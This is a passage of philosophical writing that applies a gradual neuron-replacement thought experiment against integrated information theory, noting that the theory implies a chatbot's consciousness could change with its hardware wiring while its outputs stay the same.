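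*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses Chalmers's argument against integrated information theory. The difficulty is clearest if the surgeons transfer each neuron's work to one central computer instead of to its own chip. The patient keeps talking about bright uniforms while the physical loops in the brain disappear one by one. Supporters of the theory must then say that the patient's experience faded or vanished without the patient noticing. They can accept this, because they already hold that the same behaviour can occur with or without experience. But their view also implies that a company could in principle make a chatbot conscious by moving it to chips with different wiring, without changing anything the chatbot wrote.
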